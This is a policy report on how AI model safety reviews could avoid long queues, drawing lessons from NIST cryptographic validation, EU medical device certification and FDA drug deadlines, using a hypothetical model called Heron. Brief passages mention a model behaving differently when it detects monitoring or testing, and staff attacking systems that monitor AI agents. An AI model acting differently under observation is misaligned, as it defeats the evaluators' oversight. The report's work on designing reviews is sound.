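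Heron's developer could publish its predicted rate for each kind of misbehaviour, release the model to a few thousand customers, and let an outside evaluator compare the predictions with what happens. If Heron misbehaves 20 times as often as predicted, the wider release should wait. If Heron can detect monitoring, it may behave differently while monitored, just as it may during a test, so some checks should examine the effects of its work, such as the security of the code it wrote, as well as its reasoning. This cannot replace testing for dangers such as help with a biological weapon, because the first failure in real use could be a disaster.

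## How reviews turn into queues

Tests for the worst dangers have to come before release, so a model that needs them may have to wait until an evaluator is free. If an authority hires only just enough evaluators for the number of models it expects in a year, there will usually be a long backlog.

### Why waits grow so quickly

Models arrive at uneven intervals, and some take longer to review than others. If a difficult model takes two months, the models behind it have to wait. Evaluators can't save idle time for the next rush. The busier they are, the fewer quiet periods they have to work through a backlog.

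The simplest formula applies to a single team that reviews one model at a time:

average wait = load ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of models the review team could review in a year if it always had work. Arrivals are the number of models developers submit in a year, and load is arrivals divided by capacity.

Suppose a review takes 30 days on average, the longest that Executive Order 14409 allows the US government. The team can then review 365 ÷ 30, or about 12.2, models a year. If developers submit 8 models a year, the team is busy 66% of the time, and the average wait for a review to start is 0.66 ÷ (12.2 − 8) years, or about 58 days. If they submit 11, the average wait is about 283 days.

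| Models a year | Load | Average wait before the review starts | Average wait if every review takes exactly 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 15 days | 7 days |
| 8 | 66% | 58 days | 29 days |
| 10 | 82% | 138 days | 69 days |
| 11 | 90% | 283 days | 141 days |
| 12 | 99% | 2,160 days | 1,080 days |

The formula assumes that models arrive at random, independently of one another, and that the team takes them in order. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than average but a few are much longer. With an average of 30 days, about 63% of reviews would take less than 30 days and 5% would take more than 90. If every review took the same time, the wait would be half as long, as the last column shows.

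These are long-run averages. A team that started with no backlog would have shorter waits at first, and at 11 models a year the average wait could take decades to reach 283 days. But a rush of releases can cause delays much sooner. If five models arrive on the same day and each review takes 30 days, the average wait is 60 days and the last model waits 120, even if no others arrive that year.

### NIST's queue for cryptographic modules

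The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent institute of the US AI testing centre, has had a long queue of cryptographic modules to validate for use by federal agencies. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data. A manufacturer hires an accredited private laboratory to test its module. The laboratory sends its report to a government office, run jointly by NIST and Canada's cybersecurity centre, that decides whether to validate the module. Licensed AI evaluators would work in much the same way if a government had to approve each of their reports.

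Private laboratories did the testing, but modules still queued at the government office. By May 2024, modules under the newer of two standards were waiting 728 days, up from 647 the previous October, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through the process. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel module spent at least 341 days on NIST's public list in 2025 and 2026, 250 of them waiting for its review to begin.

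Reviewers had to read hundreds of pages of technical documents, some of them in unsearchable files, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). Adding laboratories would only have given the reviewers more reports to read.

In 2024, NIST offered manufacturers a quicker, less rigorous review that led to an interim certificate lasting two years instead of five. The testing laboratory atsec reports in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that the queue was much shorter by the time NIST closed the offer. The less rigorous review was more likely to miss problems, and NIST planned to return to full reviews in 2025.

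CyberScoop reported that by early 2026 NIST had cut its backlog to about six months, and that its last 30 validations had taken 348 days on average. NIST had lost more than 700 staff in a year, including about 89 from the laboratory responsible for this work. The programme's manager said the office had made progress despite those losses, but that the queue would have been shorter without them.

The wait for a reviewer has since become much shorter. On November 23, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) included 183 modules and named 174 of them. Only 12 of the named modules were waiting for a review to start, and 8 of those had reached that stage within the past four weeks. The other four had been there since 2025, but they may not have been waiting for a reviewer, because NIST doesn't start a review until the laboratory has paid a fee. About 50 modules were waiting for a laboratory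 to answer the reviewers' comments. NIST's experience shows that an office can recover from a bad queue, but the interim certificates make it hard to tell how much of the recovery came from greater efficiency.

### Europe's shortage of assessors

The European Union had too few outside assessors for medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, manufacturers of many devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess devices before sale. The stricter rules also applied to devices already on the market, so thousands of existing products needed new certificates.

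There were only 25 notified bodies for medical devices in 2021 and 36 in 2022, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, their trade association. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates, the Austrian National Public Health Institute reports in its *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission paid for.

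In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines. *Transitional periods for the MDR and IVDR*, from the Dutch health inspectorate (IGJ), explains that certificates issued under the old rules would remain valid after May 2024. Most devices in the highest risk classes have until the end of 2027 to comply, and the rest have until the end of 2028. The UK government's notice *Impact of extension of Medical Device Regulations transitional period* gives pacemakers as an example of a device with the earlier deadline. The extension kept useful devices on sale, but it also let any that would fail the stricter check stay on sale for years longer.

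By February 2026, the 52 notified bodies for medical devices had received nearly 33,000 applications and issued about 18,000 certificates. The difference doesn't measure the queue, because some applications were refused or withdrawn and a single application can lead to several certificates. But the process was slow. Of the bodies that had issued a certificate covering both a company's quality management and a product, 51% typically took 13–18 months after signing a contract, and another 41% took longer.

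Assessors caused only part of the delay. On average, the manufacturer accounted for 58% of the time and the notified body for 42%, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, a summary of an earlier survey. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half the submissions they received were complete. The bodies attributed 131 refusals to incomplete applications and 30 to their own lack of staff or other resources. The refusal figures probably understate the shortage, since a body with too few assessors can accept an application and take longer over it.

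Deadlines also made the work arrive in bursts. Applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June 2024, around the original May deadline, the largest increase between two surveys. In 2025, notified bodies cut their own assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%. Team-NB attributed the cuts to a fall in submissions, which it expected to continue until legislators voted on further changes to the rules. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, quotes Team-NB's warning that some bodies might have to close and that training a new assessor takes 12–18 months.

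If manufacturers submit many files shortly before the 2027 and 2028 deadlines, the bodies may again have too few assessors. Private evaluators of AI models would face the same pressure to lay off staff between rushes unless somebody paid them to stay available.

### What makes an AI review long

How long an AI review takes depends on the question being studied. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in ten business days. According to METR's *Updates* page, one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and a team that did only studies of that length could complete fewer than five a year.

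Few people can do this work, and training more takes time. If training an AI evaluator takes as long as training a medical device assessor, an authority that starts recruiting when a queue forms will wait at least a year before the new staff can help.

Comparing models with people also takes time. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved.

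The length of tasks that models can complete is now growing much faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, on mostly software tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They also found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

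If an evaluator paid three experts $100 an hour each to attempt each of 100 tasks, wages would total $30,000 for one-hour tasks and $810,000 for 27-hour tasks. The larger sum is about 8% of the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. At the current pace, models would be able to do 160-hour tasks, equal to a month of full-time work, in about nine months.

An evaluator can collect these comparisons in advance and reuse them for several models, so they don't have to delay each review. It can also ask experts to estimate how long a task would take, which is quicker but less reliable than watching someone do it. But the evaluator has to keep adding longer tasks, because a test that every new model passes can't show which is more capable.

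Marking the answers is also difficult. A computer can check whether a program works, but people have to judge whether a research plan is good. METR now includes some tasks that need human judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. These tasks take up experts' time even when the model finishes quickly.

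A review office can fall behind even if the number of models stays the same, because a modest increase in the length of reviews can make the wait much longer. In the example with 8 models a year, if the average review grows from 30 days to 40, the average wait rises from 58 days to 284.

### Sorting by risk

An authority can reduce the load by giving full reviews only to the models most likely to be dangerous. Suppose 4 of the 11 models get a full review averaging 30 days, and the other 7 get a quick check averaging 5 days. The team's work falls from 330 days a year to 155, and the average wait falls from 283 days to about 18.

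Stein and colleagues likewise advise public bodies to prioritise critical audits, and the EU gave the riskiest devices the earlier deadline. But a device's risk class depends largely on its intended use, which is usually clear before testing. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and its most dangerous ability may still be undiscovered.

Sorting can therefore miss dangerous models among those that get only a quick check. The authority could choose one of the seven at random each year for a full review. If these reviews found serious dangers, the authority would know its sorting was unreliable, but with only one review a year, this might take several years. A lower cut-off for full reviews would catch more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones.

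### Testing during training

Evaluators can also start before Heron is finished. If they spend 20 of their 30 days testing earlier versions, only 10 days remain after training ends. Any wait for an evaluator can also happen during training, when it doesn't delay the release.

Early testing doesn't reduce the evaluators' work and may increase it, because they have to repeat important tests on the finished model and may test versions that the developer later abandons. It shortens the delay to a release but makes the queue longer if nobody hires more evaluators.

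The main risk of treating early test results as final is missing abilities that the last stages of training can add. Doing so could also cause false alarms. A half-trained Heron may answer questions about weapons because the developer hasn't yet taught it to refuse them. A bad early result should lead to repairs and another test, not automatic rejection.

### More evaluators and shared results

When 11 models arrive a year, adding a second team that draws from the same queue cuts the average wait from 283 days to about 8. Each team would then have nothing to review more than half the time. That spare time keeps the wait short, though a legislature looking for savings might call it waste. The teams could use the time to write new tests and recheck old results, as long as they could stop when a model arrived.

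Sharing a queue also helps when both teams have heavy workloads. If 22 models arrived a year and each team had its own queue for 11 of them, the average wait would be 283 days. With one shared queue, it would be about 134 days, because no model would wait for one team while the other was free. But a hacking specialist can't take over a biology test, so an authority has to check the queue for each speciality. As at NIST, it also needs enough staff for whatever step it keeps for itself.

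Using several evaluators risks missing problems in a model if some evaluators are less careful than others. This risk is greater if developers can choose their evaluator, because a shorter wait gives them another reason to pick the one that does the least work.

Countries can also divide the work through mutual recognition, in which each accepts the other's results. The American and Canadian governments already accept a single validation for cryptographic modules. For AI, British staff might test Heron's ability to help with biological weapons while American staff test its ability to hack. This would save time and spare the developer duplicate requests.

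The drawback of recognition is that it removes a second opinion. Suppose Heron is dangerous and each country independently has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If both test the same ability and either can stop the release, the chance that both miss the danger is 4%. If one country tests and the other accepts its result, the chance is 20%. But recognition would also reduce false alarms. If each country has a 5% chance of wrongly holding back a safe model, the chance of this happening is almost 10% with two separate reviews and 5% with one.

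The countries could recheck a sample of each other's reviews and test twice for the worst dangers. They would also have to share enough evidence to trust the results, which is difficult when some of it is secret. Such trust can break down even between close allies. In September, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from British testers, though the request was short-lived.

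### Automated tests

Software can take over some of the work. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and other researchers from NIST and several companies, describes a system in which laboratories submit test evidence in a standard, structured form. The system is meant to improve the quality of submissions and make reviews more efficient. NIST eventually hopes to cut validation time to days, according to CyberScoop.

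An AI authority could start by using software to catch incomplete applications, which caused so much trouble in Europe. If Heron's developer left out the model's token limits or a test record, the software could return the file the same day. The missing document would then delay only that developer and wouldn't take up an evaluator's time.

Automated tests of the model itself can run overnight and repeat thousands of known attacks after every update. But somebody has to think of the attacks first. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, automation is much better at repeating tests than at inventing them, though this may change soon because models are improving quickly.

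Automated tests can miss new kinds of danger, and a developer can tune its model to resist a fixed set of attacks. An error in the scoring software can also cause a false alarm, so a person should examine a failed test before it holds up a release.

### Company audits and short release checks

Much of what evaluators need to know about a developer doesn't change with each model. The developer's security, its rules for internal use and its staff's willingness to report problems may stay much the same for a year. Brundage and colleagues propose examining these in periodic deep audits, reviewing major changes such as new releases when they happen, and using automated monitoring for things that change quickly.

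Suppose five developers release a total of 30 models a year. A full 30-day review of every model would take a team 900 days. If the team instead spent 60 days a year auditing each developer and 3 days checking each release, the total would be 390 days. Each finished model would need only the three-day check before release.

Medical device rules also separate the review of a company's quality management from the review of its products. But 62% of the notified bodies that have certified quality management alone take 13–18 months to do it, so company audits are not necessarily quick. They help reduce queues because they can take place between releases.

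The main risk is that the audit misses a dangerous model, since even a well-run company can train one. Three days is too short to find everything Heron can do, so the audit has to check whether the developer's own tests were thorough. If it contradicts the developer's results or finds a large jump in ability, Heron should get a full review. This would cause some false alarms, but fewer than giving every model a long review and holding it back while evaluators investigated each odd result.

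### Findings that expire

A certificate for a cryptographic module normally lasts five years. A finding about an AI model may have to lapse much sooner, when the model changes. If a single certificate covered everything about Heron, any change would either cancel the whole review or leave an outdated conclusion in force. Separate findings with their own expiry conditions avoid this. For example:

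| Finding | Expires when | What evaluators repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Staff follow the company's safety policy | A year passes or a serious incident occurs | The company audit |
| Heron completes fewer than 5% of a set of hacking tasks | The developer trains Heron further or gives it new tools | The hacking tests |
| Heron's filters block 99% of known attacks | The developer changes the filters or someone finds a new kind of attack | The automated attacks |

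Suppose the five developers each update a model once a month, or 60 times a year in total. If every update needed another 30-day review, the reviews would take 1,800 days, enough to keep five teams busy all year. If evaluators repeated only the affected tests, at an average of five days per update, the reviews would take 300 days.

Somebody has to notice when a condition no longer holds. The developer could send the authority an automatic record of changes to Heron's weights, tools and filters, and an embedded evaluator could check that the record was complete. The evaluator would also have to follow outside research, because some changes, such as the discovery of a new attack, happen outside the company.

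If the conditions for keeping a finding in force are too broad, the finding may survive a dangerous change. Conditions that are too narrow will fill the queue with harmless updates, many of which will be late. They can also create a perverse incentive, because the developer has a reason to leave a weak filter alone if repairing it cancels a finding and forces Heron off the market for a month. The rules should let the developer make urgent safety repairs immediately and have evaluators check them afterwards.

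## What drug review shows about deadlines and errors

In most years between 1985 and 1992, new drugs took more than two and a half years on average to get through the FDA, the American drug regulator. Congress then let the agency charge companies for reviews, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Reviews became much faster, but researchers still disagree about whether the deadlines also let more dangerous drugs through. An AI authority with a fixed review window would face the same question.

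### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The FDA sets the rules and reads the evidence, but companies run the trials. The agency does not test drugs itself, as *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a guide for emergency physicians, explains. Carpenter and Ezell and GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, describe the main steps:

1. The company tests a molecule on animals. Before it can test the drug on people, it needs the FDA to accept it as an "investigational new drug".
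2. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in people without the disease. Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients.
3. The company submits an application with all its results. The FDA can refuse to review an incomplete one.
4. The FDA gives a drug priority status if it promises significant gains over existing treatments. Other drugs get a standard review.
5. Reviewers weigh the drug's risks against its benefits. They either approve it or send the company a letter listing the problems, and the company can fix these and resubmit.
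6. After approval, the FDA monitors reports of side effects and can require more trials.

If a serious problem emerges after approval, the agency can add a boxed warning to the label. The drug then stays on sale, whereas a withdrawal means no warning could make the risk acceptable, according to *US postmarketed drug removals*.

The FDA's final review is a small part of the drug approval process. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that human trials typically last five to ten years and that about 90% of the drugs that enter them are never approved. The FDA sees the trial results at roughly the same time as the company, so its reviewers can already know a drug well when the application arrives.

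### Why an agency may wait too long

If the FDA approves a drug that damages the liver, doctors report the patients who fall ill and newspapers name them. If it spends an extra year reviewing a drug that would have saved lives, patients die of their disease during that year, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one, and to ask for one more study.

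Sometimes one more study is the right choice. Suppose a new heart drug has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it would prevent 50 deaths a month, and a 10% chance of having a hidden defect, in which case it would kill 2,000 people before the FDA withdrew it. Another trial would take six months. If the drug had a defect, the trial would have an 80% chance of revealing it, and if the drug were safe, the trial would never show otherwise.

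Approving the drug now costs 10% × 2,000 = 200 expected deaths. Waiting costs 90% × 50 × 6 = 270 deaths from the delay, plus 10% × 20% × 2,000 = 40 from a defect that the trial misses, or 310 in total. Approving now is better, but small changes in these invented numbers reverse the answer:

| Case | Expected deaths if the FDA approves now | Expected deaths if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 200 | 310 |
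| The trial takes three months | 200 | 175 |
| The chance of a defect is 20% | 400 | 320 |
| The defect would kill 4,000 people | 400 | 350 |

An official blamed only for deaths the drug causes would ignore the 270 deaths from delay. In the first row, that official would compare 200 deaths with 40 and choose to wait, and 110 more people would die as a result.

The harm from delay also depends on what patients can take in the meantime. If an existing drug prevents 45 of the 50 deaths, each month of waiting leads to only five deaths. For this reason, the FDA's priority status speeds up review of the drugs whose delay would do the most harm.

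### Fees in return for deadlines

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how slowly the FDA approved drugs than about the drugs it rejected. The agency had too few reviewers, but for decades it had opposed charging companies fees, arguing that its reviews benefited the public and not the industry. Woodcock and Junod write in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, the FDA's own history of the fees, that the delays also encouraged incomplete applications, because companies counted on a slow start and finished their paperwork while they waited.

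The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay for reviews. According to BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, the industry supported the fees once it was agreed that they would be reasonable, that the money would go entirely to improving reviews, and that the FDA would commit to target dates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* notes that Congress meant the fees to supplement public money, not replace it.

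The FDA aimed to review 90% of priority drug applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within 12 months, later cut to 10. Officials knew that Congress had to renew the law every five years and that missed targets could put the fees at risk.

With the money, the FDA increased its medical and scientific reviewers by about 77%. The Congressional Research Service found that the average approval time fell to about 20.8 months in 1993–1996. GAO reported that the median for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. These times include any months a company spent fixing its application. Progress was uneven, and the time for standard drugs with an entirely new active ingredient rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001.

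The FDA still meets most of its targets. Its *Performance Report to Congress* shows that the agency met all ten of its review goals for applications received in the 2024 fiscal year. It approved 76% of that year's priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first round of review.

The user-fee law required the FDA to keep up its own spending on drug reviews, so food safety and medical devices received a smaller share of its budget. GAO also found that drug reviewers left at higher rates than similar staff in other federal health agencies, and that some may have skipped training to meet the deadlines. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend the fees on many of the activities that track a drug's safety after approval.

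The AI Now Institute objects that the FDA must regularly show its budget to the companies that pay its fees, which gives them leverage over their regulator. The objection would be stronger for frontier AI, where an agency might depend on fees from about five companies.

A drug is not approved automatically when the regulator misses its deadline. In April 2025 the deadline for Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine passed without a decision. *First PDUFA date missed on RFK Jr.'s watch* (BioCentury, 2025) reports that staff were ready to approve the vaccine, but that a senior official held it back until the health secretary agreed. The deadline gave the company little protection against political interference, but it made the interference easy to notice.

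### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline makes delay easy to see, because anyone can count late decisions. But the harm from a rushed decision takes years to appear and is hard to trace to the rush. Officials who once had a reason to wait may therefore have a reason to hurry as the deadline approaches.

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of this effect, which found more safety problems among drugs the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline than among drugs it had approved at other times. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in their data. That July, KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link* reported that Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) later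 had severe safety problems.

In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) first looked at when approvals happened. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. No such peak existed before 1992. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in their approvals moved too. This is strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions.

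The evidence on safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. If 5% of other drugs got a boxed warning, that would imply about 15% of the near-deadline drugs did. The withdrawal figure is much less precise because withdrawals are so rare. The researchers suspected that officials under time pressure cut short the final discussions about warnings and how doctors should use a drug.

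Another explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they would reach the deadline more often and would cause more problems later even if the FDA had unlimited time. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at a similar stage of review before deadlines existed, and the link between near-deadline approval and later problems remained.

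FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study still contained data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for these, the link was no longer statistically significant. In a later study of 219 drugs, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues again found no link between review timing and later problems.

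But another 2017 study, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues), found that safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). It followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010.

The two 2017 studies counted different safety events. The FDA staff counted only boxed warnings and withdrawals, which affected at most 41 of their drugs. Downing and colleagues also counted the FDA's safety announcements, which gave them 123 events to analyse. The larger number makes a moderate effect easier to detect, though some of the announcements may have concerned milder problems. The FDA staff also had an interest in defending their agency's decisions. Some effect on safety seems likely, but it is probably smaller than the 2011 estimates.

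Officials may also rush decisions when they have no legal deadline. Cohen and colleagues found that 15% of American drug approvals came in December, almost twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in December, at the end of a month or just before a major holiday had more reports of serious side effects. The pattern also appeared in other countries, and the timing of companies' applications did not explain it. The researchers think officials want to finish pending work. If so, removing formal deadlines would not eliminate rushed decisions.

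### Is faster review more dangerous overall?

Rushing in the last weeks of a review could be harmful even if shorter reviews are generally safe. Downing and colleagues found fewer than half as many safety problems among drugs reviewed in under 200 days as among the rest. The clearest cases may be approved fastest, so this does not show that haste improves safety, but it is evidence against the idea that short reviews are necessarily careless.

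The withdrawal figures depend heavily on the years chosen. GAO found that the FDA later withdrew 1.56% of the drugs it had approved in 1993–1996, but 5.34% of those from 1997–2000. The rate rose only from 3.10% for drugs approved in the eight years before the fees to 3.47% for those approved in the eight years after. If the FDA approved about 32 new drugs a year, that rise amounts to about one extra withdrawal among eight years of approvals. The agency reasonably objected that the four-year groups contained too few withdrawals to compare.

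Other studies also found little change over time. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* found no statistically significant difference in boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 later left the market for safety reasons, and that this share stayed the same throughout the period. It warned that a stable rate could hide weaker reviews if monitoring had improved.

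Withdrawals reflect the harm done by approved drugs, but not the benefit of approving drugs sooner. If the fees brought a drug to patients ten months sooner, and it prevented 50 deaths a month, the earlier approval saved 500 lives that no safety database would record. Cohen and colleagues estimated very roughly that rushed approvals caused 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not observe how many patients the same drugs had helped. They acknowledged that if regulators are normally too cautious, some haste might do more good than harm. Even then, relaxing the standard only in December would make little sense.

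### Approving early and checking later

Some patients can't wait for a complete set of trials. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate marker, such as a shrinking tumour, that may predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. More than 80% of these approvals are for cancer drugs, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*.

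The evidence available when a drug is approved is limited. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* examined 32 accelerated approvals from 2009 to 2018. The typical approval was based on trials with 164 patients, and the trials after approval had 520. If everyone in a trial takes the drug, a side effect that occurs in one patient in 500 has a 28% chance of appearing at least once among 164 people and a 65% chance among 520.

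By the time of that study, 19 of the 32 approvals had become regular ones. An unconfirmed drug can stay on sale for years until the agency acts. The FDA approved Avastin for breast cancer in 2008 and revoked that approval in 2011, after a further trial failed to show that it extended lives. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market from 2011 to 2023 although its later trial found no meaningful benefit. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* points out that patients bore the risks of both drugs in the meantime.

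Many follow-up studies run late. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports that 1,147 of the 1,636 open studies the FDA had required were on schedule in the 2024 financial year. The other 30% had missed a date. These figures cover all kinds of drugs, so the rate for accelerated approvals alone may differ. A 2022 law requires companies with accelerated approvals to report on their progress twice a year, and FDA guidance sets the first report at 180 days after approval.

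A company has little reason to hurry a study that could end its sales. An AI authority could reverse that incentive by making early permission expire. For example, it might let 1,000 customers use Heron for 60 days while evaluators finished their tests. The permission would then lapse unless the tests had confirmed that Heron was safe enough. Expiring permission would not work for published weights.

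### Registering trials in advance

Drug companies can report selectively too. Suppose a useless drug goes through a trial that measures 20 independent outcomes, such as blood pressure and sleep. If each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A company that picks its main outcome after the trial can report a successful one and ignore the rest.

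Advance registration prevents this by requiring the company to name the main outcome before it sees the results. The chance that the drug looks effective through luck alone then falls back to 5%. Registration also leaves a record of trials that a company would rather not disclose. In the United States, companies must enter most trials after Phase I in a public register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient.

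Drug trials are also hard to hide because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, they involve hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians as well as the FDA. A developer can test a model overnight with nobody else present, so a register of AI tests would be much harder to enforce. Heron's developer would also have to register the version, the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and the score that counts as dangerous.

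### Deadlines for models that change every few months

Because a drug doesn't change after approval, doctors can keep learning about it for years. In Downing and colleagues' study, the first safety problem typically emerged 4.2 years after approval. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. At the current pace, a leading AI developer would release about five newer models during a ten-month review, and few people would still be using the reviewed model after four years.

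Deadlines for AI reviews have to be much shorter than those for drug reviews, and they may also weaken the review more. A drug reviewer who runs short of time reads existing trial results less carefully. An AI evaluator often has to produce the evidence during the review, so a short deadline leaves fewer attempts to draw out the model's abilities and lowers the chance of finding a dangerous one. An authority could reduce this difference by requiring developers to submit their own completed tests first, as drug companies do, and by starting the review period only when the submission is complete.

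The tradeoff in delaying a model also differs from that in delaying a drug. Customers can keep using the previous model while they wait for Heron, so they lose only the benefit of Heron's improvements. That loss may be small for someone drafting emails, but large for a hospital that needs Heron to find flaws in its software. The possible harm from release is much greater than for most drugs. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Heron would help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people, and a month of testing would reveal the danger 80% of the time. Waiting would prevent 800 expected deaths, so releasing Heron a month earlier would have to save more than 800 lives to justify skipping the test. The case for waiting is weaker if attackers can already get the same help from another model.

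For AI, such numbers would be guesses. An authority should still estimate and publish both the harm from delay and the harm from missing a dangerous model, because otherwise it will tend to count only the error people blame it for.

If officials fund the authority through developers' fees, they should from the start reserve part of the money for monitoring models after release, instead of waiting ten years as Congress did with drug fees. They should also judge the authority on the accuracy of its decisions as well as on how many it makes on time.

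Cohen and colleagues suggest putting drugs approved during a rush in a "holding tank", where some would get a second review before final approval. An AI authority could do the same with models that pass in the last few days of a review window. If a second team with twice as much time kept finding dangers that the first had missed, the authority would know within months that its deadline was too short.
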